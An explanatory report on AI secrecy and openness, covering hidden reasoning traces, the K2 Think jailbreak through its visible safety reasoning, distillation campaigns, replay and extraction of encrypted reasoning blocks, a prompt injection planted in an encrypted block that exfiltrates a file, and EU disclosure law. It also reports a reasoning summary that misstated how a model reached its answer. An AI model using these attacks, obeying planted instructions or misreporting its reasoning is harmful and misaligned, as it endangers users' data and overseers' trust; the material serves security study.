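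The applicant could use this trace to check the arithmetic, and the bank could use it to find where the model went wrong. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, point out that a correct answer can come from sound or faulty reasoning, and users can't tell which without the trace. Developers also monitor traces for signs of unsafe or deceptive behaviour. Traces are imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

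But a rival who knew the applicant's details could also use this one trace to work out all four of the bank's numbers. He would need about thirty queries to learn even their proportions from decisions alone.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer give customers their models' full reasoning traces, and usually provide summaries instead. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for this. Rivals can train their own models on the traces. A trace can also reveal a model's safety rules, private data from the conversation, or dangerous details that the answer leaves out. In one of the paper's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 answered a question about car theft with harmless advice for manufacturers, while its hidden trace described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Developers could train models not to think about such topics,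 but this might make the traces less reliable for monitoring.

### K2 Think's visible safety rules

In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 (2025), a university and a technology company in Abu Dhabi, launched K2 Think, an open-source reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that showed users its full reasoning. Two days later, a security firm announced that it had used this reasoning to get past the model's safety rules.

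Adversa AI's *AI Reasoning Leakage Vulnerability* explains that when K2 Think refused a request, its reasoning trace revealed the rule behind the refusal. The firm's testers could then word their next attempt to get around that rule. If the model refused again, the new trace revealed another rule. Adversa AI wrote that the model complied after five or six attempts, though the firm's published example shows only three.

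Adversa AI's co-founder, Alex Polyakov, called this proof that explainability and security "may be fundamentally incompatible", according to SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features*. The case doesn't support such a broad claim. Adversa AI recommended removing the safety rules from traces and limiting repeated attempts. A model could then still show how it solved a maths problem, or tell a user that it had refused because the request involved a crime. Polyakov also said the attack might not work on other models, because few products show their full reasoning.

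Adversa AI did not report how many attempts it would have needed without the traces, so it is unclear how much the traces helped. Hiding them might not have protected K2 Think for long, since anyone could download the model and read its reasoning on their own computer. Hidden reasoning also does not make a model secure. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) got past the safeguards of four commercial reasoning models in 94% to 100% of tests. The four models included OpenAI's o4-mini, which hides its traces.

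### Why rivals want reasoning traces

Companies often distill their own models, training a smaller, cheaper version on a larger model's outputs, but a rival can also train a model on those outputs without permission.

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training examples. If an example contains only an applicant's details and the word "refuse", the rival's model has only that word to learn from, and would need many such examples to learn the bank's rule. If the example also contains the trace, the model can learn each step of the calculation and apply the steps to new applicants.

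Zhang and colleagues, whose work Panfilov and colleagues cite, trained a small model on the answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini gave to 10,000 questions. Trained on the answers alone, the small model scored 68.4% on a maths test. It scored 76.0% when trained on reasoning traces that another model had reconstructed from the answers and reasoning summaries. The real traces might have raised the score further.

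Some traces are less useful to a rival than others. Luo and colleagues gave reasoning traces from several models to other models to read. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest traces and often skipped elementary steps. In one chemistry problem, it added 48, 18 and 36 without explaining where the numbers came from. Strong models could use Astra's traces with little loss, but weaker ones sometimes failed to give an answer that the trace already contained. This suggests that a rival with a weak model would gain less from very compact reasoning, although the experiment did not train models on the traces.

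In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Attempts to get Claude's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer |
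| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None mentioned |

About four-fifths of the exchanges came from MiniMax, which mainly targeted Claude's skill at coding and using tools. Many of them would therefore have been useful to a rival even if Claude's reasoning traces had been completely hidden.

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts with high confidence, using internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. But it competes with the three companies, and used the announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports. It also gave no measurement of how much the copying had improved their models.

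Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ThePrint reports that Anthropic has now accused seven Chinese labs of distillation and said operators linked to Alibaba ran the largest campaign. Google has described a smaller campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

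### Encrypted traces that worked in the wrong account

A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, such as writing a program. Instead of storing that reasoning, many providers encrypt it and send it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The customer can't read the encrypted block, and the provider's system rejects altered blocks.

In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green found that unaltered blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic worked in a different conversation and even under a different account (*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, 2026). This suggested that each company was using one key for all its customers.

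In one of Green's tests, a model reasoned about a social security number on one account, and the number then appeared in a conversation on another account. But the replayed blocks usually had no visible effect, and he found no reliable way to reveal their contents. When he reported the problem, OpenAI said it could not reproduce his results. Anthropic said it saw no security implications but might change its advice to developers.

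Most blocks were not tied to a particular model either, which then gave Panfilov and colleagues a reliable way to read them. A company might train its best model extensively not to reveal its reasoning, but a cheaper model from the same company could read the blocks and was easier to get to repeat them. The attack worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with exceptions such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose blocks no other Claude model could read.

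Because the original traces were secret, the researchers checked the recovered text by comparing its length with the number of reasoning tokens that the companies reported for billing. On 120 programming problems, the two numbers were usually close. This is good evidence that the researchers had recovered most of the reasoning, but it doesn't prove that every word was right. They estimated that a rival could decode 10,000 traces for about $720.

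#### Secrets in published conversations

Developers sometimes publish their conversations with AI systems, often without knowing what the encrypted blocks contain. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these conversations from the websites GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. They recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to access online services. Sensitive information appeared in 0.3% of the blocks, but because a conversation can include many blocks, it appeared in 4.9% of the conversations.

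These totals include data about people whom other researchers invented to test AI systems. The blocks from real users' sessions included 62 access keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. By a broader count, these blocks contained 704 sensitive items, but 640 of them also appeared in the visible conversation. The other 64 appeared only in the encrypted blocks.

Some users have exposed their secrets while trying to remove them. When a user asks a model to remove passwords from a conversation or a set of files, the model may list every password in its hidden reasoning. The user then publishes a conversation that looks clean but still contains the full list in an encrypted block.

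#### Tying each block to its owner

Panfilov and colleagues told the companies about the flaw before publishing, and by August 2026 the attack no longer worked. They also proposed a more thorough repair. Its simplest part is to include the customer's account number in each block, protected against tampering. The system would then reject a block submitted from a different account.

The second part ties each block to its conversation and to the block before it. It uses a hash, a short code calculated from some data, which changes completely if the data changes at all. The code that goes into block n + 1 is

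hₙ₊₁ = H(user, session, H(rₙ, s₂), s₁)

where H is the hash function, rₙ is the reasoning in the previous block, and s₁ and s₂ are extra values mixed in to make the codes harder to guess. A block that someone moves to another conversation, or puts after the wrong block, no longer has the right code.

Tying each block to everything before it would be safer, but it would prevent customers from shortening a long conversation or switching to a cheaper model halfway through. Linking each block only to the previous one allows both, but an attacker could still replay a whole conversation in order, though this would take more effort than replaying a single stolen block.

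The new codes also can't protect blocks that people have already published. To protect those, a company has to retire its old keys, which prevents customers from resuming old sessions unless the company reissues their blocks. A company could avoid sending out encrypted blocks by storing traces on its own servers, but this costs more, and some customers choose services that keep none of their data.

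Better encryption would not stop every leak. Green showed that the length of a model's reasoning can reveal a secret even if nobody can read the reasoning. If a model does a long calculation when a secret digit is 1 and a short one when it is 0, the size of the encrypted block reveals the digit. The time the model takes to answer also reveals it, and even an ordinary chatbot user can measure that.

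OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a separate effort to extract reasoning, which the company stopped. The earliest known activity was in the first week of July 2026, when the flaw in the encrypted blocks was still open. The operators obtained the protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, not by breaking the encryption or getting into stored conversations. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence.

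### Extracting a trace from the model that wrote it

Tying encrypted blocks to their owners does not stop an attacker who gets a model to repeat its reasoning. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) exploited the way models use tools, such as a calculator or a search engine. Providers often discard a model's reasoning after each answer, but keep it available during tool use so that the model can continue where it left off. During that time, an attacker who controls the tool can try to get the model to copy out its reasoning.

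Qu and colleagues first tested EchoCoT on three open-source models, whose real traces they could see. They counted an extraction as nearly exact if its length was within 10% of the original and at least 90% of the tokens matched. On one set of questions, EchoCoT achieved this for 31% to 66% of traces, depending on the model. With a stricter threshold of a length within 1% and 99% matching tokens, it succeeded for 23% to 46%.

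They then tested five commercial models from Google and Anthropic. In one case, they extracted 33,463 tokens from a Gemini model whose reported trace length was 32,948 tokens. The small difference may have arisen because they counted tokens differently from Google. Many of the extracted traces were also consistent with the companies' summaries, but nobody outside the companies could check the traces word for word.

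Qu and colleagues used the reported token counts and summaries to judge how complete each extraction attempt was. Companies could stop publishing the counts and summaries, but customers would then know even less about what the model did. Withholding this information also did not fully prevent extraction, and Qu and colleagues concluded that companies need several layers of protection.

A rival may be able to get useful reasoning from a model even if the original trace stays hidden. Luo and colleagues turned off models' hidden reasoning, or reduced it as far as possible, and had them write their reasoning openly through a tool. On 80 competition maths problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 25% of the time without reasoning, 91.3% with the visible reasoning, and 97.5% with its normal hidden reasoning. The visible text may differ from the model's hidden reasoning, but it helped the model solve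 the problems. A rival could train on it.

### Why defences against distillation can fail

Companies also try to make their models' outputs less useful for training. Researchers usually test such a defence by distilling a student model from the protected outputs and measuring how well it performs. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a serious rival would then train the student further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely.

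If a student model never solves a certain kind of problem, reinforcement learning has no success to build on, so the model makes little progress. If rough reasoning traces help it solve the problem once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning can make that success more common. The traces therefore don't have to be accurate copies to be useful. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either method alone.

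The first defence tested, antidistillation sampling, alters a model's outputs so that they make poor training material. At its three settings, it reduced the protected model's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three settings at first harmed the students, the models trained on those outputs. After reinforcement learning, however, the students from the two weaker settings almost matched one trained on unaltered outputs. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but only because the protected model had become so bad. Customers probably wouldn't accept even a 10% loss of accuracy.

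Javaheri and colleagues next tested summaries, the defence that the big companies use. They had a small model expand the summaries and answers into longer traces, and trained a student on the result. After reinforcement learning, this student did about as well as one trained on the full traces. The same was true for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, two commercial models whose full traces the researchers had extracted for comparison. They also tried the method on a Gemini model, but could not obtain its full traces because Google had already fixed the flaw that would have exposed them.

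The student models in these experiments had at most three billion parameters and were trained only on maths, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that rival companies train. Javaheri and colleagues expect them to, because a summary reveals information whatever the size of the model. They still see some value in summaries, which can hide passwords and make more work for a rival.

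A company could leave more out of its answers, but this would also hurt its customers. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all the steps, and so does a rival who wants to train a model on it. Companies can also restrict answers on particular subjects. Anthropic stops Claude Fable 5 from answering many questions about cybersecurity, which reportedly kept a rival from using its answers to improve a model's hacking skills.

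Javaheri and colleagues think looking for patterns across many requests would be more promising. One request for a detailed data analysis looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of similar ones from hundreds of accounts do not. But Anthropic found that a single reseller controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Detection may also come too late. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

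### What hidden reasoning costs users

Users who can't see a trace have to rely on the company's summary, which may be misleading. Panfilov and colleagues found many summaries that did not match the decoded reasoning. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 solved a competition geometry problem. The summary described the model working through the triangles in the figure, but the decoded trace showed that it recognised the problem and stated the correct answer, 60, before doing any calculation. A teacher or researcher who wanted to know whether the model could solve new problems would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the summary.

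Full traces would not always solve this problem. Some of the GPT-5 reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues decoded was in broken shorthand that an ordinary user would struggle to follow. An expert reading the trace could at least see that it was hard to follow, but could not tell this from a neat summary.

Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for users to protect their own data. They can remove a password from the visible conversation, but they can't check whether an encrypted block of reasoning still contains it. Panfilov and colleagues advise people to delete all of these blocks before publishing a session that may have involved private information. This is safe, but it can prevent others from resuming the session where it stopped, and people share long research tasks partly so that others can continue them.

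People who resume someone else's session also take a risk, because an attacker may have hidden an instruction in an encrypted block. This is a form of prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI will read it and treat it as an instruction. In one test, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a program to add a slide to a presentation. Because of a planted block, the program also sent the presentation to an attacker's server. The instruction wasn't in the visible conversation, so neither the user nor software monitoring the text could have found it there.

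Panfilov and colleagues think that, commercial interests aside, letting users see the full reasoning would be safer, because many more people could then look for signs of dangerous behaviour. They suggest that companies consider no longer encrypting the reasoning traces of older models. A rival would gain less from copying an outdated model, though users of the newest models would still see only a summary.

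## When secrecy protects a system and when it does not

Encryption can protect a reasoning trace even if everyone knows how the encryption works, as long as the key stays secret. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs made this a requirement for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). He wrote that a cipher must not need to be kept secret and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

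Under the principle, designers should assume that the enemy will get hold of a design, but they don't have to publish it. An army that loses a cipher device can't quickly replace every copy, but it can change the key in minutes.

### What a learned model has instead of a key

The four secret numbers in the bank's model do not work as a key, even though the program is useless without them, because a key has to stay secret while the system is in use. An observer can watch a good cipher encrypt any number of messages without learning the key, but can work out the bank's whole model from four exact scores.

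A key also works equally well whatever its value, so the owner of a stolen key can pick another at random. The bank's weights are useful only because they predict fairly well who will repay. If a rival stole them, the bank could not switch to a rule that favours applicants with more debt. Retraining the model on the same loan records would produce nearly the same weights. For a similar reason, an attacker who has never seen a model's parameters can often fool it by practising on a substitute trained on similar data.

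A defender who chooses at random among several defences has a secret that works more like an encryption key. In the game that Fenaux and colleagues analysed, however, keeping the choice secret lowered the error rate by at most about one percentage point. Encryption can still protect a model's files if the attacker doesn't also get the key. Cylance encrypted its malware detector but shipped the key inside the product.

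A model that is safe only while its parameters stay secret violates Kerckhoffs's principle. Secrecy may still delay an attacker, but the owner can't easily restore it once the parameters leak.

### What AI can learn from computer security

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, look for lessons in decades of debate about openness between security researchers and companies. They accept that hiding a design can help, because attackers first have to work out what they are attacking. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it can create false confidence and it keeps outsiders from finding flaws and other designers from learning about them.

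They recommend writing a threat model, which states which attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which attacks it is not built to withstand. They think AI researchers have paid too little attention to the last part. The bank could state that its model resists applicants who exaggerate their income, because the bank checks income with employers, but not applicants who move debts to relatives.

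Companies can also invite outsiders to look for weaknesses. Many software companies now pay people who report flaws, and researchers usually tell the company privately and publish after a delay, to give it time to prepare a fix. These customs took decades to develop, and along the way some companies threatened people who reported flaws. Hall and colleagues see AI companies repeating this history, with terms of service that forbid or discourage the tests outsiders would need to run.

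They also argue that openness can help people who will never read a technical document. Most people can't judge an encryption method, but they benefit when experts test it in public. The same could be true of a model used to decide on loans or benefits, especially since the people affected often can't opt out.

Anonymisation is an example of how openness can improve protection. Organisations once published census records and film-viewing histories with the names removed, believing this protected people. Researchers had voiced doubts for years, but organisations took the risk seriously only after others had identified people in the published data. This research led to better methods, including differential privacy, but it could not undo the publication, which is a reason to be more careful about releasing data than about disclosing methods.

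The comparison with security is imperfect in several ways. A company can publish the design of a password system without publishing anyone's password, but a trained model may contain traces of the records it learned from. These traces also make it harder to decide whom to warn about a flaw. If a model has memorised personal records, the developer, the owner of the data and the people it describes all have a claim to know, and their interests may conflict.

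The clearest difference is gaming. A cipher works just as well when everyone understands it, but a lending rule may become less accurate once applicants know what it rewards. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this in security research. Even where gaming is possible, secrecy is not always safer, because hiding a rule can also increase a lender's mistakes.

### Why openness may help both sides equally

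Supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, say that more readers find more flaws. Companies with closed code reply that some of those readers are attackers. In a 2002 paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that under simple assumptions both sides are right and the two effects cancel out.

His argument starts with testing. Suppose flaw i turns up at an average rate of Eᵢ per hour of testing, so the chance that it is still undiscovered after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt). Testers find the common flaws early and remove them, which leaves the rare ones. Over a long period, the combined rate at which the remaining flaws turn up is roughly

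E ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. If K is 1, software that has had 10,000 hours of testing will run for about another 10,000 hours before the next flaw appears.

Now suppose that people who can't read the code take λ times as long to find flaws. If only the attacker lacks the code, his rate falls to K/(λt). But if the defenders lack it too, their t hours of testing achieve only as much as t/λ hours with the code. They leave more flaws behind, and the attacker's rate is

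(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

which is the same as if everyone could read the code. With a λ of 5, the numbers work out as follows.

| Who can read the code | What 10,000 hours of defenders' testing is worth | Time the attacker needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Nobody | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

A company that keeps its code secret seems to belong in the middle row. Anderson replied that the company's own staff do only a small part of the testing. Dozens of employees might work with the code for a year, but then tens of thousands of outsiders try the product without it. Even if each employee were 100 times as efficient as an outsider, the outsiders would soon have done far more testing.

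Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, explicitly assumes that a system has many unrelated flaws, and that people find them at random and fix them immediately. Real systems depart from these assumptions, and Anderson wanted people to debate these departures instead of openness in general.

Openness helps an attacker more when defenders know about a flaw but are slow to fix it. According to research, IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported them. Another company, given nine months to fix a flaw before publication, spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame. However, the threat of publication may also push defenders to fix a flaw.

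Secrecy can also fail when a system's flaws are related, because finding one can lead people to others. Banks protected cash machine PINs for about 20 years with processors that few outsiders had studied. This secrecy worked for a long time, but it also let weaknesses accumulate. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

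When a system has many flaws that are each very hard to find, the attacker has the advantage, however open the system is. Suppose a program has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance of having removed the one the attacker finds is only about one in a thousand.

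### When disclosure helps defenders more

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, approached the same dispute by asking how much a particular disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He named the four resulting cases after the settings where they typically occur.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
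| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

The bank might face all four situations. Publishing its program without the four numbers would tell attackers little and might help someone spot a mistake. Publicly describing a new way to forge payslips would help other lenders but also other forgers, so the bank should tell lenders privately. Announcing which applications its fraud team will check this month would help only cheats. Repeating what textbooks already say about credit scoring would make no difference.

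Swire argues that secrecy works best against an attacker's first attempt and becomes less effective if he can easily try again. Soldiers who attack a base may get one chance to discover its hidden defences, while a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times. Most AI services are more like the firewall. The scam artist in Kenya needed only 30 SIM cards and a few months to learn a lender's secret rule. Limiting queries and checking users' identities therefore makes secrecy last longer.

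Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many users, nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to install a fix. An AI model that anyone can download fits this description because its developer doesn't know who is running it. By contrast, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can change it for everybody at once and can describe its weaknesses to auditors without telling the public.

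### Weaknesses that survive the repair

Both arguments assume that defenders can use what they learn. In ordinary software, a programmer can fix a flaw by correcting the faulty lines, but a learned model usually has no such lines. The attack on 10,000 pixels described earlier exploits thousands of small weights at once, and those weights also let the model recognise ordinary images. The developer can retrain the model on doctored images, but an attacker can search for others that still work. Hall and colleagues mention AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may have more in common with biosecurity, where weaknesses are also hard to fix.

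Anderson's result changes if testing removes no flaws. Making the defenders' search harder then does them no harm, so λ no longer cancels. An attacker takes λ times as long to defeat a secret model, however long the defenders have tested it. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger than it is for ordinary software. But λ may be small, since attackers can query the model or practise on a substitute.

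Researchers have also mistaken hidden information for protection. Many early defences against doctored images worked by making the gradient useless. Suppose the bank rounded every income to the nearest $10,000 before scoring it. Raising an income from $20,000 to $21,000 would not change the score, so the gradient for income would be zero, and an attacker who relied on it would conclude that income didn't matter. But he could calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding and see that a higher income helps.

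Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used approximations of this kind to attack recent defences. They examined nine that a leading conference had accepted that year, all meant to withstand even attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on hidden or distorted gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partially.

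Defences for language models have also failed against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to get past a model's safety rules. Attackers who adapted to each defence, instead of repeating a fixed list of attacks, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero.

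Researchers could test the defences properly because the designs were public. If the designs had been secret, attackers might have needed longer to beat the defences, but users would have kept trusting protection that didn't work. Publication revealed the weaknesses but not how to fix them, so it helped defenders less here than it usually does in software.

### AI that finds flaws in open code

AI is also changing how attackers and defenders find flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 the company began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects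 itself and reports what it finds to the people who maintain them.

The table's May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, in which Coopersmith (2026) passed them on to a security mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported | Projects | Known to be patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
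| 22 May | 1,596 | 281 | 97 (6%) | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 680 | 629 (12%) | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched a larger share of the flaws over time, but the backlog still tripled. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which a project has released a fix, whether or not the project answered the report. The larger number better measures how much safer the software has become. Most of VulnCheck's findings are also candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has checked. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before any review.

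Human checking is the main bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate findings and had reviewed about 6,000. Outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they examined to be valid, but Cornelißen points out that they examined only about 17% of the total and that duplicates counted as valid. Some projects agreed to receive unchecked reports. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a smaller pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects.

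AI has so far been less reliable at repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better. A patch that passes its tests but leaves the flaw open could be worse than no patch, because maintainers may stop looking.

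Even a good repair leaves a dangerous interval before most people have installed it.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI is making the wait for a security fix riskier. AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret while a project prepares its fix protects users less than it used to.

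### Projects that closed their code

Some organisations have responded by hiding their code. The scheduling company Cal.com did so in April 2026, a decision FOSS Force (2026) criticised. *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (Pumfleet) compares open code to giving attackers the blueprints to a vault, and cites a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in the BSD kernel, a security-focused open-source project. The example shows that flaws in public code can go unnoticed for a long time, but also that AI found one that defenders could then fix. Cal.com kept a separate open version for hobbyists, and said its commercial code had by then changed considerably, so the old public code would be only a partial guide for attackers.

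In early May 2026, NHS England ordered staff to remove several hundred code repositories from public view. Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, criticise the agency for publishing no threat model and no evidence that the closures took any real advantage away from attackers. *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) objects that others had already copied the code. The objection is strong for old code, but closure could still hide flaws introduced later.

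The British government replied within weeks. In its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, it kept openness as the default and asked anyone who closes code to state who the attacker is, what publication would add, and how harm could realistically follow. It said exceptions should be narrow and temporary, and called for faster patching, which protects both open and closed systems.

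Since 26 October, according to Cornelißen, the curl project has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many. This gives attackers earlier notice of the flaws, but it saves the maintainers from handling each one confidentially.

In Anderson's model, cheaper searching for flaws would not change the balance between attackers and defenders if it helped both equally and defenders fixed everything they found. Defenders are not keeping up with the fixes, so for now AI has moved the balance towards attackers, particularly for open code with many unpatched flaws. AI also weakens his argument that outsiders do most of the testing, because a company can now use AI to test code that attackers can't see. This need not cost much. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of searching for weaknesses across nine public organisations, reports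 that a month of AI use cost £13,000.

There is little sign yet that attackers have exploited the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of 442, but its count can't include flaws that attackers found with their own AI and kept secret.

Attackers should keep their advantage as long as people find flaws faster than they fix them, and in November the backlog of unfixed flaws was still growing. A well-staffed project may be exposed for days or weeks after each discovery, while software that nobody actively maintains could be exposed for years. Learned models may stay exposed even longer, because AI also makes them easier to attack and their developers often have no lasting fix.

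## Limited disclosure: what the law requires and how auditors get access

Companies have options between secrecy and publication. A bank can tell an applicant why it rejected her application, show a regulator its records and let an auditor test its model, without giving any of them all the information it has. European law increasingly requires such limited disclosures.

### A refused phone contract

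An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in court documents, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had assessed her, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight and that the rest was a trade secret. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

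The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this law by not giving a woman identified as CK enough of this information. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done so. She went to court again, and the court asked an expert what information she needed. The expert listed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she was assigned for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said the company would also have to give her the scores it had produced with the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

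The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, for a ruling. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court confirmed that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough on its own, because most people could not easily understand them. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, might be enough.

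This is good for security too, because a formula is far more useful to a rival than to most applicants. But counterfactuals can reveal a simple formula, as the three in the refused applicant's letter did. The bank could reduce this risk by naming only one or two realistic changes. The expert's list would have revealed much more, including the formula itself, and disclosing a year of other people's scores could have reduced those people's privacy.

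Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. If a company thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In 2024, Germany's Federal Supreme Court used a similar test in competition investigations, asking whether disclosing trade secrets was suitable, necessary and appropriate (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

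In the bank's case, a judge could read all four numbers and check that the bank's letter matched them. The applicant might then learn only that her debts had counted against her and how much less debt would have been enough. She would have to trust the judge instead of the bank. This process can be slow. The Court's ruling came more than five years after CK first won, and according to its official summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the dispute now returns to the Austrian court.

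### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit. It calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Four of its articles matter most here.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Start date for credit models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks, and help them interpret its output | 2 December 2027 |
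| 15 | Provider | Make the system accurate, reliable and resistant to attack | 2 December 2027 |
| 78 | Authorities and others who apply the Act | Keep trade secrets and source code confidential | 2 August 2025 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 |

Article 15 lists several kinds of attack, including evasion, attacks on confidentiality and the corruption of training data, but does not mention gaming. Article 13 requires the provider to tell its customers about circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy or security, so the provider has to describe some of the weaknesses it must protect against attack.

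Articles 13 and 15 were due to take effect for credit models in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them by 16 months in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards for meeting the rules were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management.

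Even after December 2027, some lenders will be able to use systems that don't meet the new rules. If a provider has sold at least one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system until it makes a significant change to the design. A lender could therefore use an old system for years without the protection against attacks that Article 15 requires. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

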